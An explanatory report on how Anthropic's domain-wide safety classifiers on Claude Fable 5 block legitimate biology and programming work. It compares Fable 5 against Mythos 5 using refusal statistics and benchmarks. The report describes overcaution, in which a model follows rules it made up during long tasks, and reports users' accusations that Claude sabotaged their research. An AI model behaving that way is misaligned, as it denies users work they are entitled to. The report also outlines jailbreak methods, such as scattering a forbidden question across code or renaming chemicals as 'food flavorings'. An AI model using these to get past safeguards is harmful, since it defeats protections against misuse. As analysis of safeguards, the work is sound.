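# Do AI safety restrictions spill over into unrelated research? Domain-wide guardrails on frontier models, their costs and their effect on misuse

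## What was restricted, and what the dispute is about

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a large language model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but safeguards kept it from answering most requests in certain fields. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted partners who defend software and infrastructure. The release started an argument about the wider practice among developers of restricting their strongest models across large parts of whole fields, especially cybersecurity and biology. Developers do this because a model that can help a researcher in these fields can also help an attacker. Within about a day, users were complaining that the safeguards stopped work unrelated to attacks.

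That kind of loss is called spillover, where a restriction meant to prevent one harm takes away help with unrelated, legitimate work. Spillover is usually hard to measure because outsiders cannot see what the unrestricted model would have answered. Here they can compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, which runs on the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where no safeguard triggers, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, where one does. The difference between Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's scores on a given task therefore roughly measures how much performance is lost when a safeguard stops a request.

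### The four restricted areas

The new safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations and control whether the main model may answer. Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and for Fable 5 it extended them to four areas.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers cover writing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack, and other offensive work, such as scouting a network or moving through it from machine to machine. The restriction was broadest in biology and chemistry, where Fable 5 at launch handed over most requests. This is a domain-wide restriction, meaning it covers most of a field instead of a short list of dangerous tasks. The classifiers also target requests that are part of an attempt at distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The last restricted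 area is frontier AI development, such as building the pipelines for a model's first and largest round of training or designing the chips that run it. Anthropic expected that classifier not to affect most AI research.

The restrictions on hacking and biology are meant to stop misuse by the user, while those on distillation and AI development are aimed at other developers, who might end up with a powerful model and weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. The latter two also hinder Anthropic's competitors, and suspicion about its motives has centered on them. Anthropic added to the suspicion by leaving AI development out of its launch post, which named the other three areas. The restriction on AI development appeared on page 13 of the system card, where readers found it within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the immediate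 outcry that followed.

What a user saw depended on where they were using the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request went automatically to Opus 4.8, and a notice told the user which model had handled it. The term for this is fallback: passing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Programmers who reached Fable 5 through the Messages API, the interface by which other software calls the model, met something harsher. By default the API blocked the request and returned a reason with a category. The developer then had to send the request to another model or switch on automatic fallback. (For AI development Anthropic at first planned to weaken the answers without any notice, and dropped the idea a day later.)

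Anthropic argues that fallback is far better for the user than a refusal. That must be true for simple questions, since Opus 4.8 is a strong model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 with fallback ranked only four points above Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis. But that index averages over many kinds of task, so the gap in any one field could be much larger. The people who most wanted Fable 5 for biology presumably had problems on which Opus 4.8 had already failed.

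### Why the rules are broad

Anthropic's case for such broad restrictions starts from uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Anthropic judged that a model of this class carries a substantial risk of uplift in hacking and research biology.

Dangerous requests often look the same as innocent ones, so a narrow filter may not be enough. Much advanced work is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or task serves both legitimate work and attacks. Anthropic's example is the shell of the adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use as a delivery vehicle. Mythos 5 was better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell's assembly. That skill would be useful to both a gene therapist and somebody designing a dangerous virus.

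A jailbreak is an input or set-up that gets a model to answer despite its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for most or all of the blocked tasks. Anthropic assumes that people who could profit from cyberattacks will put sustained effort into finding one.

Anthropic also gave a simpler reason, which was that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could and accepted overly broad safeguards to do so. A narrower filter takes longer to build and test. In its launch post, the company conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. So nobody in the dispute, including Anthropic, defends the June settings as the right ones permanently.

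### The 5% figure

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

The figure comes from the company's own early data. It counts sessions, not requests, and does not separate stopped attackers from stopped students. The main limitation is that it averages over all users, including the many who never ask about cells or network security. If, for illustration, two sessions in a hundred concerned biology, the classifiers could interrupt every one of them and the average could still be under 5%.

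So a low overall rate is compatible with a near-total loss for some professions. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that Fable 5 refused every query he tried, even the word "hello". He suspected the cause was his chat history, which included biological topics. This is one user's account, and the cause is his guess, but an average across all users could neither confirm nor refute his account.

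### Chronology

- April 2026: Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, to a limited group of partners under a programme named Project Glasswing. ITPro names Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among them.
- 9 June: Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.
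- 10 and 11 June: Late on the 10th Anthropic announced that requests about frontier AI development would fall back openly to Opus 4.8, like the others. The next day it revised the system card to match.
- Later in June: Anthropic suspended access to both forms. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the withdrawal to government directives.
- 1 July: Both forms were back, with a new classifier. As Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported, it targets the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls.
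- 7 August: Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported a cut of about 85% in biology blocks. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits.
- 1 September: Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and for some users roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity.
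- 9 November: The company announced the next pair in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again one model with two sets of safeguards. Early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1.
- Late November: Users accused Claude models of sabotaging their machine-learning research, and Anthropic denied it.

All these reductions are Anthropic's own figures, and each is relative to an earlier version, so they do not show the current rate of flagged sessions. The two figures of 85% may well describe the same change. Anthropic removed most of its biology blocks within two months of launch, which suggests it thought many of them did little for safety. Commercial pressure could also explain the removal, alone or together with that judgement. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude,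 partly because of the interventions.

### Errors and deliberate breadth

Complaints about Fable 5 tend to mix two kinds of spillover. One is the false positive, a request that the classifier stops against its designers' intentions. On 10 June the writer at Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Another user posted a screenshot of Fable 5 declining to talk about mitochondria. Both look like false positives, since Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant to block school biology.

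If a toxicologist asked Fable 5 an innocent question after the August changes and the classifier blocked it, the classifier was working as intended. Anthropic had decided to keep toxicology restricted because it could not distinguish her question from the same question asked by someone who intended harm.

The remedies differ. Errors should become rarer as the classifier improves, and removing them need not weaken protection. Reducing false positives would not help the toxicologist, because the rule covers her work and even a perfect classifier would block it every time. She gets help only if Anthropic either narrows the rule and accepts some added risk, or vets her and lets her through, which is known as trusted access.

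Anthropic's wording makes it unclear what counts as a false positive. Its launch post announced that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back, then expressed the hope that false positives would not get in the way of science. Under a rule that broad, flagging a question about mitochondria is arguably correct. The August cut probably combined fewer errors with a narrower rule. Constantin presents it as a way to curb false positives, but the rule itself also seems to have changed. In June it covered most requests related to the subject. By November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it covered most biology *research tasks*, which excludes ordinary questions about cells. Counting errors therefore requires knowing which rule applied at the time.

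A model may also fail to help for reasons other than classifiers, and users may find these reasons difficult to tell apart. One is over-refusal, in which the main model itself refuses a benign request. Anthropic reports very low rates of this for Fable 5 on the general topics of its usage policy. A developer can also hold back a skill during training. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.2, keeping its abilities in some areas of AI research roughly level with those of Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model. The apps notify users of a fallback but not of a missing skill, which may explain part of the November dispute. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a spokesman who denied that Anthropic degrades answers about AI research at the time of use, but confirmed the limits in training. He attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which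 the model keeps following rules that it made up during a long task.

### Beyond one model

Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Other models have filters too, and Mint describes critics who accuse the big AI companies in general of building a kind of nanny state. OpenAI has released a model named GPT-6 Cyber that can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The separate name suggests that OpenAI, too, handles hacking ability separately from its general models. Anthropic's less expensive Claude Opus 5 also passes flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, though *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that it does so less often than Fable 5.

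### What is in dispute

One disagreement is about which legitimate work the restrictions stop, in which fields, and how much a user loses when a weaker model answers instead. The comparison between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helps answer these questions, as do the records of people whose work was interrupted.

People also disagree about why Anthropic imposed the restrictions. The company cites misuse and its wish to release quickly. Critics in Mint's report see the restrictions as gatekeeping that harms potential competitors. *Behold Mythos!* finds the release in two forms reasonable while security teams prepare for AI-assisted attacks, but objects to the limits on AI development. It compares those limits to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build applications that compete with its own.

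The third question is how much misuse the restrictions prevent, which does not depend only on the company's motive. Restrictions adopted out of self-interest can still stop attacks. Even when a company is sincere, a determined attacker can find a jailbreak or switch to another model, while the restrictions inconvenience thousands of biologists. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them so slow and difficult that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

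## How a topic classifier decides, and why it stops legitimate work

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why a login service keeps crashing, and attaches the source code and a week of server logs. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard checks the exchange in two stages. First, a probe screens it, as it does all traffic. The probe is a small detector that uses the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text) instead of the text itself. If the probe's score is low, Fable 5 answers. If the score is high, the exchange goes to a trained classifier, which is itself a language model. According to Anthropic, the probe's and classifier's results together then determine whether the safeguard blocks the exchange.

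Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the kind of system on which Anthropic modelled this one. Theirs guarded an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results, which gives a harmfulness score at every token (a word or piece of a word). One odd token could push the score up, so the researchers average it over neighbouring tokens. For an exchange that the probe escalates, the final score is

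0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

and the system refuses if this exceeds a threshold. Neither detector has a veto, so a very high probe score can outweigh a mildly reassuring classifier.

Using two stages saves computing. The probe reuses numbers that the main model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the probe only escalates exchanges to the classifier. In a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, while the whole system refused 0.05%. The classifier therefore cleared about 99 in every 100 exchanges the probe flagged.

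The classifier keeps checking while the model writes, so a single flag can stop an answer halfway through. In the apps, the programmer's request then falls back to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged text is still in the conversation after the switch back and may trigger the safeguard again, so the page suggests editing the earlier message. Opus also has its own safety systems, which may block the request too. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

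### What the classifiers learn from

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) show how to train such a classifier mostly on synthetic examples. They start from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests that span the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and having a model generate new attacks. They also add harmless requests collected from contractors.

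A classifier trained this way learns the rule only from its examples. If nobody listed a harmless topic as permitted, the classifier may well treat it as prohibited. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal.

For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules. It altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers, which are AI systems that try to break the safeguards. It also weighted the data towards long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself, running commands and reading the results. Anthropic's reason is that such tasks make widespread abuse possible. Somebody who gets a single answer about a software flaw still has to carry out most of the attack, whereas an agent could do much of it for them,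 and against many targets.

Programmers also use Fable 5 for long agentic tasks. A classifier trained on many malicious sessions of this kind may be more likely to flag a harmless one. That is a guess, and whether it happens depends on how many harmless long sessions the training data contained.

### Setting the threshold

Someone has to pick a threshold to turn the score into a decision. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless requests. Raising it does the reverse. A better classifier reduces the overlap, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

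Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds by first capping false positives, for example at an increase of 0.5 percentage points on a public set of multi-turn chats. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps. Their earlier prototype, tuned for robustness without such a cap, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An improved version aimed at the same weapons topics wrongly refused about 1.74%.

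Anthropic wanted to launch Fable 5 quickly, and its priorities for that model were closer to the prototype's. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign. According to Anthropic, this margin is much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

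Anthropic later published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not stop, in four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing a client's network by breaking into it. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust.
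- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass, but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use, such as debugging, secure coding and analysing logs. The classifiers should let these through.

Our programmer's crashing login service belongs in the last category. If the safeguard stops her, Anthropic would call the block a false positive, which suggests an accident, and also part of the safety margin, which suggests a choice. Nobody meant to stop debugging, but Anthropic picked a setting that it knew would stop some of it, and it can reduce these blocks if it is willing to miss a few more attacks.

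Before Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic added a classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic warned at the time that it would also flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

### When attackers are rare

Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop innocent people if attackers are rare enough. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier flags 99% of malicious sessions and 5% of all sessions. Out of a million sessions, 100 would be malicious, and the classifier would catch 99 of them. It would flag 50,000 sessions in total, or about 500 harmless sessions for each malicious one.

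If the classifiers caught all 100 attackers, attackers' share of flagged sessions would still be 0.2%, because it depends almost entirely on how rare attackers are and how many sessions the system flags. If attackers were ten times as common, the share would rise to about 2%. If instead the system flagged only 0.05% of sessions and still caught 99 of the 100, it would be about 20%.

A 5% flag rate is justified if stopping one malicious session is worth interrupting about 500 harmless ones. It could be well worth it when the malicious session might contribute to a biological weapon and the harmless users still get a good answer from Opus. The case is weaker if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, or if an interrupted user has a problem that only the stronger model can solve. The example also shows that we can tell very little about a person from a flag alone.

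### Why long tasks suffer more

A short question gives the classifiers few chances to make a mistake, and an agentic coding session gives them many. If each step has a chance *p* of triggering a flag, and the steps are independent, a run of *n* steps gets through with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one flag is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.78%, a single step is almost never flagged, but a run of 30 steps has a 21% chance of at least one flag, and a run of 100 steps has a 54% chance. A flag matters more in such a run than in a chat because it can spoil work already under way. An anonymous test report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, notes that when one agent starts others, a single blocked step can also halt the parent session.

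The independence assumption is doubtful, though. The steps of one session share the same files, the same goal and most of the same text, so a session that has triggered one flag is likely to trigger more. Suppose, again for illustration, that the 0.78% average came entirely from 1 session in 20, in which every step had a 15.6% chance of a flag. Nearly all of those sessions would be flagged within 30 steps and the others never would, so about 5% of sessions would be interrupted instead of 21%. When flags cluster, then, fewer users are affected than the formula predicts, but they are affected more severely. A security engineer could find the model close to useless, for example, even if a web designer never sees a warning.

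A flag rate measured on short exchanges could also be too low for long ones, because a longer session gives the classifier more text that might trigger a flag.

If the steps were independent, a modest improvement per step would help long tasks considerably. Kelly notes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that the cut of roughly 60% in cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 is an average per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Cutting *p* from 0.78% by the same proportion would lower the risk over 30 steps from 21% to about 9%.

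### Flags that the user did not type

According to Anthropic, the safeguards check everything the model reads, including the app's memory of earlier chats, search results, files and content from connected services. Something the user never typed can therefore cause a block. For example, our programmer's server logs might contain traces of an attempted break-in. This also makes the immunologist's guess about why his "hello" was refused more believable, since chat history can trigger a flag.

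Anthropic has a good reason to check context. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to the older system, which checked questions and answers separately. Replacing that system with a classifier that reads each answer together with what came before it roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities. A classifier that ignored attached files would block fewer people who merely have alarming files, but it would be easier to fool.

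### Do the filters match keywords?

The evidence mostly suggests that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do more than match words, even though questions about protein and mitochondria triggered the model's safeguards in June. The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of a model with these classifiers or very similar ones. According to the system card, the firm found that the classifiers reacted to the broader operational pattern once enough pieces had appeared together, and not just to risky keywords. On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model has to build exploits for flaws in a browser component, Anthropic reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, whereas a word filter would surely have flagged a task about exploiting a vulnerability much earlier.

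The anonymous test report covers 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of exam questions, put to Fable 5 before the August changes to the biology safeguards. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but none of the 15 on computer security, even though questions of that kind are full of security vocabulary. One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection among giraffes, which a list of dangerous words would probably not have caught.

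In June, the biology classifier seems to have detected the subject of a question. The test found blocks on 11 of 15 virology questions, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. It doesn't show that the safeguard was stricter about ordinary biology than about virology, because with 15 questions in each group the difference between 15 blocks and 11 could be chance. Detecting a subject is a legitimate design, and other developers use it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI's first-stage filter checks whether content is related to biology, and that a second system then judges whether it is dangerous. At launch, Fable 5's biology safeguard behaved as if it had only the first check.

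ALICE, another outside tester, also found that the classifiers block marginal dual-use requests inconsistently. This is to be expected when a classifier applies a cut-off to a learned score, because a small change in wording can move a request across the cut-off. A user whose question passes after rephrasing may well conclude that a particular word caused the block, even though there is no list of banned words.

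### Breadth or poor detection?

Anthropic's narrow classifiers show that a system of this kind can run with few refusals and little extra computing. In the 2025 paper, a version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this with the 2026 system, which refused 0.05% of queries and needed about 1% more computing, and describes the change as an 87% drop in refusals.

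Much of the drop in refusals comes from the choice of baseline. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, not 0.38%, because they had calibrated it to a stricter limit on refusals than the 2025 paper used. The new system's rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than that, and an intermediate version without the probe refused even less, at 0.036%. The newer system improves on the older one mainly by using less computing and resisting jailbreaks better, while how often it refuses depends heavily on the threshold.

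The 0.05% figure is a share of queries, while Fable 5's figure of under 5% is a share of sessions. By the formula for long tasks, a narrow classifier that flags 0.05% of queries would interrupt about 1% of sessions with 20 queries each, and nearly 5% of sessions with 100. Without knowing how long Fable 5's sessions are, we can't tell how much of the apparent hundredfold gap between the two figures comes from domain-wide coverage.

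The MMLU test gives a cleaner comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of the same 120 questions, including the ones on virology. Anthropic equips all its recent frontier models with its older classifier against chemical and biological weapons, so Opus 4.8 presumably had it too. This narrow safeguard let through the high-school biology questions, all of which the broad one blocked. So most of the loss in biology at launch came from the safeguard's breadth. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) more or less confirms this. It says the company blocked almost all biology queries on purpose and so avoided a delay of weeks or months.

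For the August fix, Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail. It then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier is also better at telling subtle cases apart. Still, starting with the constitution suggests that the first classifier had been roughly following the old one.

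Cybersecurity looks different. Debugging and log analysis are on the list of things the classifiers should let through, so when they stop a debugging session the rule is not at fault. An odd detail of Anthropic's billing supports this reading. Users pay for requests that the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any output, and Anthropic explains that false-positive rates were lowest in those categories as of September 2026. Blocks in other categories, which include cybersecurity, are free. By Anthropic's own count, then, the cybersecurity classifiers make more mistakes. (The broad rule flatters the biology classifier here, since blocks on innocent toxicologists do not count as errors.)

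Anthropic needs a wide safety margin because its classifiers cannot reliably tell harmful requests from legitimate ones in borderline cases, so better detection would let it block less. But better detection would not help with work such as testing a client's network. Anthropic says the legitimacy of such work depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation, and the text of a request often shows neither.

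Narrow rules still cause some spillover, and wherever a rule stops, most of the errors fall on people who work just outside it. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifier raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

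### Why the over-refusal test misses this

In the MMLU test, 36% of questions were blocked, but the system card reports very little over-refusal. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on benign prompts, it refused 0.01% through the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and 0.49% with the instructions used on claude.ai. Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% and 0.49%, respectively.

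Both results can be right because the tests used different kinds of prompts. Anthropic's prompts are on sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer, and they cover 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. The policy deals with matters such as violent extremism, so a good score means that the model does not needlessly refuse when, say, a student asks about the history of a terrorist group. The score is little guide to how the model responds to questions about gene expression or a memory error. The MMLU test has the opposite bias, since most of its subjects were chosen for being close to the restricted fields, so its 36% is not an estimate of what an average user would see.

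Anthropic's test also uses only single-message prompts, so it cannot show how errors build up over a long task, or what happens when a file or an old chat sets off the safeguard.

The refusal rate may also depend on what counts as a refusal. Anthropic measured the share of benign prompts that the model "declined to engage with", and it tested Fable 5 with classifiers and model switching active. If a prompt triggered the biology classifier and Opus 4.8 answered instead, the test would presumably record an answer. If so, a system could send every biology question to the weaker model and still have a refusal rate close to zero.

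## Security restrictions and their effect on programming and defensive work

Flag rates measure how often a safeguard interrupts people. How much an interruption affects their work depends on how much worse the replacement model does the job. This difference can be estimated for programming because Anthropic ran some of the same tests on Mythos 5, on Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and on the replacement model, Opus 4.8.

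### Fable 5 against Mythos 5

The most informative of these tests is Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in which a model works by typing commands into a terminal. Each model attempted each task five times, for 445 trials per model. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 93 of Fable 5's trials (20.9%), a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

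Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, while Fable 5 beat it by only 1.6. The safeguards removed 3.7 points, or about 70% of the lead over Opus 4.8.

That 70% rests on small differences between noisy scores. If every trial is a pass or a fail and the trials are independent, the standard error of the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 445 + 0.843 × 0.157 / 445) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. A gap of 3.7 points is only 1.6 standard errors, so chance alone could have produced it. Chance could also have produced Fable 5's lead of 1.6 points over Opus 4.8. On this calculation the safeguards might have cost nothing, or they might have cost the whole lead.

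The calculation probably overstates the noise, at least for these 89 tasks, because all three models faced the same tasks and a task that a model solves five times out of five adds hardly any randomness. But 89 tasks is a small sample of command-line work, and the flags may well be concentrated in a few of them. With five trials per task, the 93 flagged trials could have come from as few as 19 tasks. The safeguards probably lowered Fable 5's score here, and quite possibly removed most of its lead, but the 70% figure is too uncertain to treat as a measured constant.

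The loss is also larger than the flag rate would suggest. If the flagged trials had been typical and Opus 4.8 had done them from the start, Fable 5 would have lost 20.9% of 5.3 points, or about 1.1 points instead of 3.7. The difference could again be chance, or the flagged tasks may be the ones where the stronger model helps most. Opus 4.8 may also do worse when it takes over a half-finished task than when it starts one, which would matter to anyone whose session switches models midway.

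Fallback raised Fable 5's score substantially. If blocked trials had counted as failures, Fable 5 could have passed at most 79.1% of trials, fewer than Opus 4.8 passed alone. On work like this, a developer who has not set up fallback in the Messages API would do better to use Opus 4.8, the weaker model, throughout.

Even with fallback, the safeguards removed most of Anthropic's lead over a competitor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83% when Anthropic ran it on the same set-up, about one point behind Fable 5 and five behind Mythos 5.

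All of these figures are from launch, before the July classifier and the September change that cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60%. If that cut applied evenly to these tasks, about 8% of trials would now trigger a safeguard.

### Why ordinary bug-fixing hardly suffered

The safeguards made almost no difference on other tests. In SWE-bench, a model must change a software project's code to solve a real problem. SWE-bench Pro is a harder version with fixes that span several files, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that engineers have confirmed are solvable. OSWorld-Verified tests how well a model operates a computer.

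| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | about 70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | about 7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | about 3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | none |

On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 kept all but 0.3 points of a lead of more than 11 points over Opus 4.8. If a flagged trial scores 11 points lower on average, that loss means the safeguards interrupted about 3% of trials. The loss is small enough that the true rate could easily be zero.

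Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the contrast. To fix a bug, a model reads files, edits a function and runs the tests, and Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use. At a command line, the model may also have to set up a server, change permissions or recover data from a damaged file, using many of the same commands as an intruder.

Anthropic also had good reason to try its classifiers on the best-known coding benchmarks before launch, so Fable 5 might do a little worse on private code. CursorBench, which the maker of the code editor Cursor built from its own staff's tasks and outside traffic, provides some evidence against this. Cursor ran the test and measured Fable 5 at 72.9%, against 64.3% for GPT-5.5. There is no Mythos 5 score for comparison, but Fable 5 is clearly still a strong programmer with the safeguards in place.

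Results on FrontierCode support the same conclusion. Open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks from real changes to their projects. On the hardest subset, Fable 5 scored 29.3% with its safeguards on, and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. A gap that wide would be hard to explain if Opus 4.8 had been doing much of the work in the Fable 5 run.

If every step carried a small, independent risk of being flagged, very long tasks should have suffered most. FrontierSWE offers a rough check on this, with 17 engineering problems, such as making a production compiler faster, and 20 hours allowed for each. Fable 5 still came first with an average rank of 2.12, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 3.26. That result fits better with flags clustering in certain kinds of work than with an independent risk at every step.

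### Tasks that the classifiers block by design

Anthropic reported no Fable 5 score for the programming benchmark ProgramBench. In this benchmark, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The model has no internet access and no tool for translating the program back into source code. The 200 programs range from small command-line utilities to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite.

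Anthropic left Fable 5 out because the cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task. It also removed programs with unreliable tests, which left 166. Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden tests for these programs, depending on how many sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 passed between 79% and 88%. So a user whose requests fall back to Opus 4.8 loses about 5 percentage points.

Restrictions on reverse engineering block some legitimate work by design, not through false positives. Reverse engineering includes working out how a compiled program behaves, which attackers do to look for weaknesses in software they have no source code for. A company might want a model's help with the same task to replace an old program whose source code it has lost.

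Fable 5 lost its lead in security work because the classifiers fired consistently on all the hacking benchmarks. It performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them, so Anthropic reported no separate results for it. Some of the skills these benchmarks test are part of defenders' everyday work. In one test, Anthropic asked models to find unknown flaws in open-source software without any hints. Mythos 5 produced at least a memory-safety crash on 80.0% of the targets and Opus 4.8 on 61.5%. The gap was much smaller, 83.8% against 78.1%, on a test where models had to reproduce a known flaw from a description.

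The restrictions therefore considerably hinder a maintainer who wants to find bugs before an attacker does, but they have less effect on one who only needs to reproduce a reported bug.

### Refusals during a defence competition

Benchmarks contain few requests from people under attack. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams keep live systems running while professional hackers attack them. The organisers authorise the exercise, so every request was legitimate.

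The conversations involved three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, and counted flat denials, polite deflections and advice too generic to act on. By this measure the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

Requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest (30.5% against 11.2%). The comparison seems to be between different requests that students happened to write, although Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent. Someone who types "payload" is probably doing a different task from someone who asks about a firewall rule, and the task may explain more of the gap in refusals than the vocabulary does.

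The published rates also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such vocabulary, so roughly seven in eight refusals must have involved none of it. The researchers' own analysis supports this. Predictions of refusal based on attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. So the models apparently learned to refuse requests whose overall meaning is close to that of an attack, which includes much defensive work.

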